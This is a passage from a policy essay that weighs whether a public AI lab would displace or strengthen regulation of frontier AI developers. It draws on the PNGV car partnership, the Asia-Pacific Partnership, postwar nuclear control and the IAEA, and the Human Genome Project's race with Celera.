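The best evidence of the industry's motives comes from Robert Chapman, technical head of the government's half of PNGV. In a 1998 RAND report that Sperling quotes, Chapman wrote that the industry's "primary motivation" was to avoid federal fuel efficiency and emissions standards. Chapman worked closely with the companies but did not speak for them, and Sperling concedes that their true motives are hard to document. Sperling lists several other possible motives, including access to government laboratories and a sincere wish for better relations with regulators.

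After the 1994 election, insiders generally believed that only aggressive lobbying by the three carmakers had saved PNGV's funding. Yet according to *Updating Automotive Research*, also by Sperling, in Issues in Science and Technology, the carmakers received only about a third of the money at first and less than 1% by 2001. They passed most of that initial share on to suppliers and other contractors. They apparently valued something besides the money. It could have been protection from regulation, but it could also have been free use of Oak Ridge's neutron source, which the companies also praised to GAO.

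Environmental groups argued at the time that the industry used PNGV to forestall higher standards. Mother Jones' *Gore's Gassy Excuse* called it a "smokescreen" against stricter air quality rules. The critics had good evidence that the industry hoped for this, but that evidence doesn't show whether it worked.

### Would Congress have blocked the rules anyway?

The main rival explanation is that carmakers and their allies in Congress had enough votes to stop higher standards with or without a research programme. The day after the launch, the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton's Greenhouse Plan to Use Voluntary Approach* (1993) reported that the coming climate plan would contain no mileage standard, although officials had "hotly debated" one. Administration officials gave this explanation themselves, saying Congress had firmly resisted both stiffer fuel standards and higher energy taxes. Their explanation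 was more than an excuse, since the administration had withdrawn a broad energy tax that July under pressure from Congress and industry.

The votes of 2000 also fit this explanation. In *Anti-Environment "Riders"*, Nader reports that the House passed a transport bill containing the rider by 395 votes to 13 in May, and he blames the car industry for the rider. Four weeks later the House voted to eliminate PNGV's funding, which a conference with the Senate later restored. If representatives had been relying on PNGV to justify the freeze, they would have had good reason to keep it. Many of them seem to have disliked both regulation and subsidies.

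In the 1999 Senate debate, the opponents of higher standards apparently made their case without PNGV too. Slade Gorton, the Republican who introduced the resolution against the rider, said they warned of unsafe roads and tiny cars. In the Congressional Record's *Department of Transportation and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (1999), he complained that the industry had already made all their arguments 25 years before. PNGV was six years old, so if he was right, it played no part in their case. But Gorton opposed them and may have left out an argument he found inconvenient.

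Chapman said the companies wanted to avoid emissions standards as well as fuel economy standards, and PNGV was supposed to help with both problems. But while PNGV was running, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted emissions limits, known as Tier 2, that were much stricter than anyone had expected in 1993 and even threatened the diesel hybrids PNGV had chosen. The companies and the partnership were the same in both cases, but Congress had restricted only the fuel economy regulator. Congress is therefore a much better explanation for the fuel economy freeze than PNGV.

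PNGV could still have caused a delay within the administration. The regulator could already change the standards without a new law. It had lowered the standard for cars in the 1980s and routinely set the one for trucks. It therefore had about two years to act, from PNGV's launch until the first rider became law in November 1995. According to *The Green Machine Challenge*, by the American energy efficiency group ACEEE, the climate plan of October 1993 instead ordered a year's study of ways to cut car emissions. The regulator's own proposal, in April 1994, covered only trucks and had got no further than a request for comments.

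That delay may have mattered because the rider froze whatever standards the agency had already issued. A higher truck standard finished by October 1995 would have survived the clause as Congress wrote it, although Congress could have written a harsher one. If the clean-car agreement persuaded the White House to wait even a year, it could have delayed higher standards by much longer. The draft answers show that officials were using research to put off questions about standards, but nobody has produced a memo showing that they dropped a rule because of the research. Fear of Congress could also explain their caution.

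### FreedomCAR and the return of standards

In January 2002 George W. Bush's administration replaced PNGV with FreedomCAR, a partnership with the same companies that concentrated on hydrogen fuel cells. FreedomCAR dropped the production prototypes planned for 2004. Sperling found the structure and management essentially unchanged and considered the new programme a sensible update. But he did not expect fuel cells to noticeably reduce fuel consumption until at least 2015. Unless the government also acted to reduce consumption in the meantime, he wrote, it would deserve the criticism that FreedomCAR was a way of "short-circuiting" stronger fuel economy standards.

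In April 2003 the regulator raised the truck standard by a modest 1.5 mpg, to 22.2 mpg by model year 2007. This was the first increase since 1996, and the administration made it while also promoting FreedomCAR.

Congress was still unwilling to go further, and in the summer of 2003 senators supported a goal of using less oil without supporting a rule to achieve it. In June they voted 99 to 1 for a plan to cut projected oil consumption by a million barrels a day by 2013. According to Bamberger, opponents of higher CAFE standards especially welcomed the plan because it did not require the government to raise those standards to meet the goal. In July the Senate rejected a 40 mpg standard for cars by 65 votes to 32. It then voted 66 to 30 for an alternative that required the regulator to set new standards by a deadline without specifying a figure, gave it more factors to consider, and authorised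 research on hybrid and diesel vehicles.

This is closer to displacement than anything in the record of PNGV, because senators considered a specific rule and a softer substitute in the same month. But a proposal with 32 votes was far from passing, and the Senate abandoned the whole bill for an older one two days after adopting the substitute.

Congress raised the standards in 2007, fourteen years after Clinton promised a car that would make much regulation unnecessary. The new law required an average of 35 mpg by model year 2020. President Obama's White House then proposed reaching 35.5 mpg four years sooner and setting the first federal greenhouse gas limits for cars.

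Clean-car research did bring some benefits. GAO found that the companies were already using more aluminium and other light materials in ordinary vehicles, though it did not try to establish whether federal research was the reason. In a study for RAND, *A Vehicle for Change PNGV*, Trinkle (2009) judged the technical results limited but found that the partnership improved relations between the government and the industry. That finding is compatible with friendlier relations making rules easier to write or making officials less willing to impose them.

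### The Asia-Pacific Partnership

Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate in July 2005 and launched it in January 2006. Canada joined later. According to EBSCO's reference entry *Asia-Pacific Partnership (APP)*, the seven members together produced about half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The entry describes the partnership as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol. Each member set its own goals, and none accepted a binding target or a duty to pay.

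The US government's *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2006) lists the partnership's eight task forces, which covered aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining, steel, cleaner fossil energy, renewable energy, and power generation and transmission. These were sensible places to look for savings, since heavy industry and power stations produce a large share of emissions. The task forces soon had nearly 100 projects and activities.

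The funding was small for a group of that size. The Bush administration proposed $52 million for fiscal year 2007 and later committed up to $47 million, about a fifth of what GAO counted for PNGV in an average year. The government hoped that private investors and development banks would add much more. It reported that a $500,000 American grant to a Chinese coal company had "leveraged" $120 million of investment in a power plant that burns methane from a mine. The grant paid for less than half a percent of the project, and it is unclear whether the project would have happened without it.

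Claims about results have a similar weakness. *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2007), an American fact sheet, estimated that energy labels on televisions in China would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 17.7 million tons a year, equal to taking three million cars off the road. This was a forecast for one project rather than a measured result. Even if fully achieved, the cut would equal roughly a tenth of one percent of the members' annual emissions.

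Critics said the partnership let the American and Australian governments appear active on climate change while refusing the limits that other rich countries had accepted. Its defenders replied that it brought in China and India, which had no binding targets under Kyoto, and dealt with the industries where those countries' emissions were growing. The members declared that it would "complement, but not replace" Kyoto (*Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate*, 2006). This made sense for Japan, which had a Kyoto target, but the United States and Australia had no Kyoto obligations to complement.

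The dates make it hard to argue that the partnership displaced Kyoto. The United States had rejected the protocol in 2001 and Australia in 2002, and it took effect among the remaining countries in February 2005, five months before the partnership was announced. Australia ratified the protocol in December 2007 while still a member of the partnership, after an election brought in a new government. The partnership, which closed in 2011, might have weakened support for a stronger successor to Kyoto, but the Copenhagen negotiations failed over disagreements much older and larger than this programme.

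### How the two programmes score

| Test | Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles | Asia-Pacific Partnership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did founders or supporters present it as the answer? | Partly; officials denied that it replaced standards but cited it when asked about them | Partly; members called it a complement to Kyoto, including two that had rejected Kyoto |
| Did it displace a binding rule? | Probably not in Congress; it may have delayed one inside the administration | No identifiable rule |
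| Did any binding rule reach the source of the risk meanwhile? | Yes: the frozen fuel economy standards and new exhaust limits | In some members: Kyoto targets in Japan and later Australia, and new American car standards |
| Did binding rules follow later? | Yes: a small increase for trucks in 2003 and the 2007 law | Partly: the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries choose their own targets |

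Neither programme looks like a proven case of displacement. PNGV comes closer, because a regulator with the power to act was considering a specific rule while the programme was running. Carmakers were already under binding standards, so a minimum stayed in place even during the freeze. A public AI lab could do more damage if it delayed the first binding rule on frontier developers, because no earlier standard would apply in the meantime.

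The later history of the car programme suggests that a government can keep a research partnership with companies while also regulating them. In 2011 the partnership took a third name, U.S. DRIVE, which the National Academies describe as very much in line with its predecessors. By then the partner companies were working under rising fuel economy standards and the first federal greenhouse gas limits for cars.

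## International control of atomic energy, 1946 to 1970

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, and no international rule limited them, whereas American carmakers were already under fuel economy standards when the government began its research partnership with them. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on how to control the weapons. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Their proposal, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, called for an international body that would do its own research, like a public AI lab, but would also own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made material for bombs.

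### Why inspection alone would fail

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by trying to make inspection work. The obvious scheme was for countries to promise not to build bombs and to admit inspectors while continuing their civilian atomic energy programmes. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants unanimously rejected this scheme, mainly because civilian and military programmes share most of their steps. Both need uranium, and a reactor that produces heat also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what the owners of a lawful plant intended to do with its product.

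Inspection would also need a large staff. One estimate was 300 inspectors for a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion. They would have to check people as well as meters, including the whereabouts of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that good candidates would want the job, and thought it might attract the sort of man who had once joined a prohibition squad. People in any country, including the United States, would also resent foreigners with special privileges asking questions in their factories.

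The other main objection to relying on inspection alone was that the inspectors would fall behind. They would not know what to look for if a secret factory used a process new to them, and a government that wanted to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible. The controlling body would therefore have to do its own research and know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it.

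The consultants proposed international ownership through an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would mine all uranium, run all the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled it controlled every later step. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law whatever they intended, and other countries would have a warning long before a bomb existed. The consultants thought it far easier to spot a banned activity than to prove that a permitted one had a hidden purpose. MAGIC, the proposal for a single permitted AI lab, relies on the same idea.

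Less dangerous work would stay in national or private hands. Countries could run research reactors and some power stations under licence, with fuel leased from the authority. The fuel would be "denatured", or treated so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. This was the weakest technical part of the plan, because denaturing in this sense is not possible (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). But the consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and they wanted the authority to be the best-informed body in the field partly so that it could redraw it.

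The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would have some too.

The consultants' report is a strong argument for giving a regulator its own laboratory, but not a trailing one. Defenders of a modest public AI lab hope that it will train inspectors. The consultants also wanted inspectors with research experience, but they wanted that experience to be at the frontier, and they planned to ensure this by forbidding everyone else to do the most dangerous work. Staff at a trailing AI lab would know less about the newest methods than the companies they might later inspect, and the lab would own nothing that the companies needed.

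### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to negotiate for the United States. On 14 June 1946 Baruch presented his plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He kept the proposed international authority and the argument that it needed advanced knowledge. According to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority "must itself be the world's leader" in the field to detect misuse.

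The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* identifies one major change, in enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on swift and certain punishment that no country could veto in the UN Security Council. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with anything up to war, whatever the UN's voting rules.

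Zaidi and Dafoe find other changes that made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. One was to begin with a survey of uranium, which would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union held two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe also write that Baruch shifted mining and refining to private industry, but his speech is vaguer. It put uranium under the authority's "dominion" and left the exact form of control until later.

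Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and only then agree on how to verify compliance. Each country's own law would set the penalties, and the veto would remain. The United States refused to disarm first. It was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army.

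The U.N. commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Department of Energy considers the plan to have failed by early 1947.

By then neither side was negotiating in earnest. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American government had given up hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest something similar in Moscow. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him add permanent inspection to the Soviet proposal, because the Americans were attacking its absence. Stalin agreed, but in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and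 Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

A fairer version of the plan would probably have failed too. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his state. American officials expected to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry with an oxcart, but the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

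### Atoms for Peace and a smaller agency

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a plan that was much easier to agree on. Governments with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would store it safely and distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity. Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace*, admitted that the first contributions would be small, but thought it a "great virtue" that the plan could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection and control. The negotiators of 1946 had failed to agree on such a system, and his plan left that problem unsolved.

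The Soviet government was sceptical and at first wanted all sides to promise never to use atomic weapons, but it eventually joined the talks without that promise. Countries unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it began work the next year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*.

The agency could give technical help, supply nuclear material, set safety standards and apply safeguards, which are checks, through records, measurements and visits, that material meant for peaceful use has not gone into weapons. But it could apply safeguards only to projects it supplied or projects where the governments involved asked for them. It had no right to enter a weapons plant or to stop a government from building one. If it found cheating in a project under safeguards, it could cut off its help and report the cheating to the Security Council.

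The agency made little use of even these modest powers in its early years. Hardly any nuclear material passed through it, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly, and the United States had already negotiated its own agreements with 39 countries. India and other developing countries opposed safeguards, with Soviet support. The agency's first general rules for safeguards, in 1961, covered only small reactors.

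Meanwhile the two largest arsenals grew enormously. The American figures below are declassified government counts, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953, when Eisenhower gave his speech | about 1,170 | about 120 |
| 1957, when the agency began work | about 5,540 | about 660 |
| 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect | about 26,000 | about 11,600 |

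### Was Atoms for Peace a cover for the weapons build-up?

Some historians think the speech's main purpose was to distract from this build-up. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, calls it a propaganda exercise and has good evidence that propaganda was at least part of the plan. On 30 October 1953, less than six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower's government approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons like any other munitions if the country was attacked. Eisenhower recruited C.D. Jackson from the publisher Time Incorporated to promote American intentions abroad, and Jackson wanted to challenge the Soviet Union's "near monopoly of 'peace' propaganda".

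Eisenhower's aides also suggested setting contributions of nuclear material at a level the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would struggle to match. The United States raised its contribution over time from 100 kilograms to 40,000, and Krige notes that this did not hold back its arsenal at all. The plan therefore failed by Eisenhower's own measure, since he had said it would "begin to diminish the potential destructive power" of the world's stockpiles.

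According to *A Thousand Years into One*, politicians used talk of the peaceful atom to soften the reaction to big steps in weapons development even before Eisenhower did. Democrats, for example, called for a "global atomic Marshall Plan" shortly after Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme.

Krige, however, misdates Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat. He puts it in 1953 and presents the speech partly as a response to the outcry, but the test took place in March 1954, three months after the speech. Bravo cannot explain why Eisenhower proposed the programme, though it may help explain why Washington promoted it so hard afterwards, for instance at the large scientific conference in Geneva in 1955.

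The speech also drew attention to nuclear weapons, which is odd if it was meant to distract from them. Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its stockpile grew daily. He added that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in its armed forces.

Other historians take his stated aim more seriously and think he wanted to break the deadlock over disarmament. TMIA's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* traces the programme to a secret panel under Oppenheimer, which warned Eisenhower early in 1953 that the Soviet Union would soon have enough weapons to destroy a hundred American cities in a surprise attack. If both sides gave up equal amounts of nuclear material, the Soviet Union would lose a larger share of its smaller stockpile. Krige treats the aides' proposal as a way of strengthening American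 supremacy, but it could equally have been an attempt to slow the build-up the panel feared. The two motives are hard to separate, and Eisenhower may well have had both.

An article in Time concludes that the Atoms for Peace "stunt largely worked", because people still picture the United States as peace-seeking and nuclear energy as a source of life. The speech may have shaped those images, but that doesn't show it affected the number of weapons. The American arsenal had already grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to 841 in 1952, before the speech.

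The speech did not displace a treaty either. The Baruch Plan had failed almost seven years earlier, and according to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), interest in international control fell sharply once the Soviet Union rejected it. The closest thing to a rule that the speech displaced was the promise not to use atomic weapons that Moscow first demanded. Washington had refused that promise, and it included no way to verify compliance.

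Atoms for Peace may also have done harm by spreading nuclear technology. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. A public AI lab could create a similar danger if it published methods or models that others could misuse, and this would add to any harm it did by displacing regulation.

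### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

By 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs as well, and many other countries had reactors and trained physicists. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on most issues, but neither wanted more nuclear powers. In 1968 they and dozens of other governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect on 5 March 1970.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including any they produce themselves. Countries had previously accepted safeguards for particular reactors or shipments, but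 the treaty made them compulsory for the whole civilian programme of every member without nuclear weapons.

The nuclear-weapon states accepted much less. They may not give nuclear weapons to others or help non-nuclear states to build them, and they must negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming. The treaty does not limit the number of their warheads, set a date for reducing them, or require inspections, although these states have since voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors. They could go on designing, testing and deploying weapons, though the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed in a separate 1963 treaty not to test above ground or underwater. France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

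Within these limits, the treaty has probably worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back.

Iraq's case later supported the doubts that the consultants of 1946 had about inspection. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors, but secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a site they visited regularly. One method used large electromagnets, an approach the Americans had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. They had known about the method but had not expected anyone to use it, and their job was mainly to check the material Iraq had declared.

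### Did the agency grow into a regulator?

The IAEA is the most encouraging precedent for people who expect a weak public body to become stronger. Its safeguards were voluntary at first, and 13 years later it had compulsory ones to enforce. But this power came from a separate treaty, which governments negotiated because they feared the spread of the bomb, rather than from the agency's own growth. The agency's statute hardly changed. Without the treaty, it would presumably have kept inspecting only what countries chose to show it.

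The agency made the treaty easier to carry out. By 1968 it had inspectors, tested and revised rules, and a governing board that included both Cold War blocs. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, already inspected civilian plants in six countries, but the Soviet Union did not trust West Europeans to inspect one another. A new global body would have taken years to set up, so the agency's early work probably removed one reason for delay. That was a smaller benefit than causing the rule would have been. An inspection agency for AI would still need a law or treaty that obliged developers to let it in.

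The results on the four tests are mixed. Eisenhower told the General Assembly that "many steps" would have to follow the agency's creation, so he did not claim that it would solve the problem by itself. There is no good evidence that the agency displaced a rule. While it was still weak, the 1963 test ban was the only important limit on the superpowers' weapons programmes, and the ban let them keep building warheads and testing them underground.

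Whether binding rules followed depends on which countries one sees as the source of the risk. Countries without nuclear weapons came under binding rules in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, through a treaty and an interim agreement between the two governments. Each side used its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance, and the IAEA had no part in it.

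A public AI lab could lead to the same uneven result. Frontier developers might support strict rules for newcomers while keeping their own most capable models exempt, and the lab's former staff could become very good at inspecting companies that were never the main danger. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests, with AI in mind, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this, but the enforcement that proved feasible did not cover the countries with the most weapons.

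The most dangerous nuclear programmes belonged to governments, which could be bound only by treaties they accepted. The comparison with AI fails here because private companies build most advanced AI, a difference that Zaidi and Dafoe list first, and a government can regulate companies on its territory without their consent. Stalin's refusal to give up his bomb is therefore weak evidence about whether a country can license its own AI developers. A government that opened a public lab and left those developers unregulated could not blame the lack of regulation on a foreign veto.

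Other governments would still have to control developers abroad, and the problems of 1946 would return. Checking compliance would probably be harder than it would have been then. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an international authority could have taken over the whole supply without much disruption to ordinary industry. AI developers use chips and data centres that also serve many harmless purposes.

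## The Human Genome Project and Celera

Unlike the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which depended on forbidding everyone else to do the most dangerous work, the Human Genome Project could not ban private work. It still changed what a private competitor could sell, without getting far ahead. No other historical case supports a public AI lab as strongly. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and eventually China took part. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

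### Giving the data away every day

In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda to agree on how to share their results. John Sulston, a British biologist, drafted the rules that became the Bermuda Principles. Large laboratories would put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters online, preferably every day, and would send finished sequence to public databases immediately. American policy had previously allowed them six months to release their data.

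Sulston and his American colleague Robert Waterston had already worked this way on the genome of a nematode worm. Daily release kept laboratories from duplicating each other's work and exposed mistakes early. It also made genes harder to patent, because nobody can patent what is already public knowledge. The drug company Merck used the same tactic in 1994. It worried that other companies' patents on gene fragments would obstruct its research, so it paid for Waterston's laboratory to sequence such fragments and publish them within 48 hours.

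Some scientists disliked the rules. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who boycotted the meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machines were working properly. But the funders could insist on them. The Wellcome Trust made the principles a condition of its grants, and the NIH required release "as rapidly as possible". When Germany's research ministry wanted to give selected drug companies privileged access to its laboratories' data, American officials warned that this would exclude Germany from the project, and the ministry gave way. Even so, Maxson Jones and colleagues found that in 1997 some laboratories were still releasing data only every three months.

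### Celera enters the race

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter, who had opposed the Bermuda Principles, announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years and for much less money than the public project. The public laboratories first cut DNA into pieces of about 150,000 letters, mapped where each piece belonged, and then sequenced the pieces one by one. Celera skipped the mapping. It broke up the whole genome at once, sequenced millions of short fragments, and used a computer to fit them together by their overlaps. This "whole-genome shotgun" method was faster, but the public project had rejected it because the human genome contains many near-identical passages that could cause errors in assembly.

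Venter suggested that the public project sequence the mouse instead. Some people called for an end to its federal funding, and in June 1998 a House of Representatives committee held a hearing on whether Celera had made the project redundant. Francis Collins, who led the project, argued that Celera's shareholders might decide to stop giving data away. The committee was persuaded that both efforts should continue. "It very nearly became privatised," Sulston said later, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Dispute over human genome data*.

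The public project then sped up, moving its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promising a rougher draft before that. It concentrated the work in five laboratories and bought the same new sequencing machines that Celera used, from the company that had backed Celera. In June 2000 Collins said that the project had done most of its human sequencing in the previous 15 months, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000).

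Talks between the two sides had broken down that March. The Sanger Centre's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000), which gives the public side's account, reports that the public project had by then sequenced more than twice as many letters as Celera. The public project had started eight years earlier and had more data, so it was not trailing in the ordinary sense, but Celera was moving faster.

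Ari Patrinos, who ran genome research at the Department of Energy, then invited Collins and Venter to his house, where the three met four times, as they told reporters at a White House (2000) briefing. On 26 June 2000 President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair announced what was effectively a tie, though neither side had finished. The public project had mapped fragments covering 97% of the genome and sequenced 85% of that, while Celera had put together a first assembly.

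### What Celera could still sell

Both sides published in February 2001. The public sequence was free to everyone without conditions. Celera kept its data on its own website, under terms it had agreed with the journal *Science*. Smaglik (2000) reported that publicly funded scientists could download up to a million letters without signing an agreement, while privately funded users had to promise not to commercialise their results or pass on the data. The limit for academics applied weekly. Anyone who wanted more could subscribe, and making a product required a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory.

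Celera could charge only for data that people could not get free. Whenever the public project released a stretch of DNA, Celera lost its exclusive hold on it. Customers knew in 2001 that the public project would cover everything by 2003, so they were paying for a head start of at most two years. Venter said the drug companies that signed up "didn't want to wait for it."

In April 2005 Celera announced that it would stop selling genome data and put it in the public domain. The company was still losing money, according to Pollack (2005) in *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information*. Venter, who had left by then, welcomed the decision and spoke of companies holding on to gene data with "little or no commercial value", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. But Celera's head start had been lucrative. Agres, in *Dueling Databases*, puts its income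 from selling access at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The public project also did less to stop patents than people often think. Publishing a raw sequence did not prevent anyone from patenting a test or drug based on it, and the project's own laboratories obtained many patents on genetic material. Venter thought daily release had sped up patenting, because other companies could download the data each night and file claims on it.

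### How much did Celera rely on public data?

In its 2001 paper, *The sequence of the human genome*, Celera reported that it had combined its data with the public project's. The two sides disagreed bitterly about how much the public data had contributed.

Celera had cut the public sequence into pieces of 550 letters and fed them into its computer along with its own fragments. In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston pointed out that each piece overlapped the next by exactly half its length, so a computer could easily reassemble the public sequence. They tested this on chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished. When they cut it up as Celera had, half of the reassembled sequence lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random fragments, which a real shotgun method produces, the figure was only 11,000, even though they used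 two and a half times as much data. They concluded that Celera had not produced an independent genome sequence.

Celera scientists Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that a single finished chromosome was far too easy a test. When they cut up all the public data, most of which was still a rough draft, and allowed for errors, the figure fell to 6,800 letters. They argued that the order of the genome had come from Celera's own 27 million fragments.

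Later evidence mostly supports Celera's claim that its method worked. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) describes an assembly Celera made in 2001 from its own shotgun data. The assembly's order and orientation agreed 97% with the nearly complete public sequence. But Venter had originally planned to read each letter ten times on average, and Celera stopped at about five. The free public data probably let it publish sooner. A public AI lab that published its methods might likewise reduce what companies could charge while also helping them build the next model.

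### What two years of exclusivity cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams used Celera's temporary control over access to some genes to measure how much exclusivity slows later research. She identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that Celera had sequenced first. Celera controlled access to them through contracts until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003. Williams compared them with 2,851 genes that had entered the public domain in 2001 and that Celera never controlled.

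| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of papers linking the gene to a trait or disease, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps overstate the effect. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera was more likely to be first with genes that interested fewer people. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001. She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once Celera's control ended. Finally, she compared genes that Celera had held for one year with genes it had held for two. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict how long Celera had held it, yet scientists still knew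 less about the genes held for two years several years later.

Williams estimates an overall reduction of roughly 20 to 30% in later research and product development. The separate estimates vary more widely. For papers, the reduction is about 15% after adjusting for earlier research and about 45% in the comparison over time. Some scientists may have switched to other genes, so these figures may overstate the total loss of research.

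The study gives good evidence that free public data was valuable even when it arrived only a year or two after the private version. It does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If Celera brought the whole sequence forward by a year or two, that benefit could outweigh the research it held up. Williams suggests that a one-off payment to Celera might have been better than letting it restrict access.

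### A monopoly is a different problem from a hazard

The harm from Celera's sequence came from the company's monopoly on access, which the genome project ended by releasing a free copy. A dangerous AI model can cause harm through what it does or what people do with it. If a company trains a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, a weaker public model does not remove that ability, however many people use the public one. Regulating frontier developers mainly means controlling hazards of this kind.

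A public AI lab might also weaken a monopoly less than the genome project did. The human genome was a fixed target, and once the public project reached it, Celera had little left to sell except tools and analysis. AI development has no such endpoint, so a public lab that stays two years behind will always offer something two years old. Customers may pay a private lab to avoid that delay, since Celera's customers paid millions of dollars to avoid a shorter one.

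Cheap public models would probably still take some customers from the companies, particularly for routine work, and lower profits could leave less money for training the next model. But the companies might instead hurry to stay ahead, as foreign carmakers did when PNGV alarmed them. Competition certainly sped up the public genome project, and probably Celera too. The public project accepted more gaps in its draft so that it could publish early, and it was able to fill them in later. An AI developer that cut short its safety tests to keep up might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

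Williams's result also looks less welcome when the research is dangerous. If a public lab released a method that made models better at hacking, the same increase in follow-on work would include better hacking tools.

The genome project is not a case of legitimacy cover either. The four tests barely apply, because governments were not using the project to answer demands for limits on private sequencing.

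### Would companies adopt published safety methods?

Defenders of a public AI lab can still reply that companies would use the safety research it published. The genome race gives this some support, since each side used the other's work even when relations were terrible. Celera used the public maps and sequence, and by June 2000 the public project was adding Celera's shotgun approach to its own for the mouse genome.

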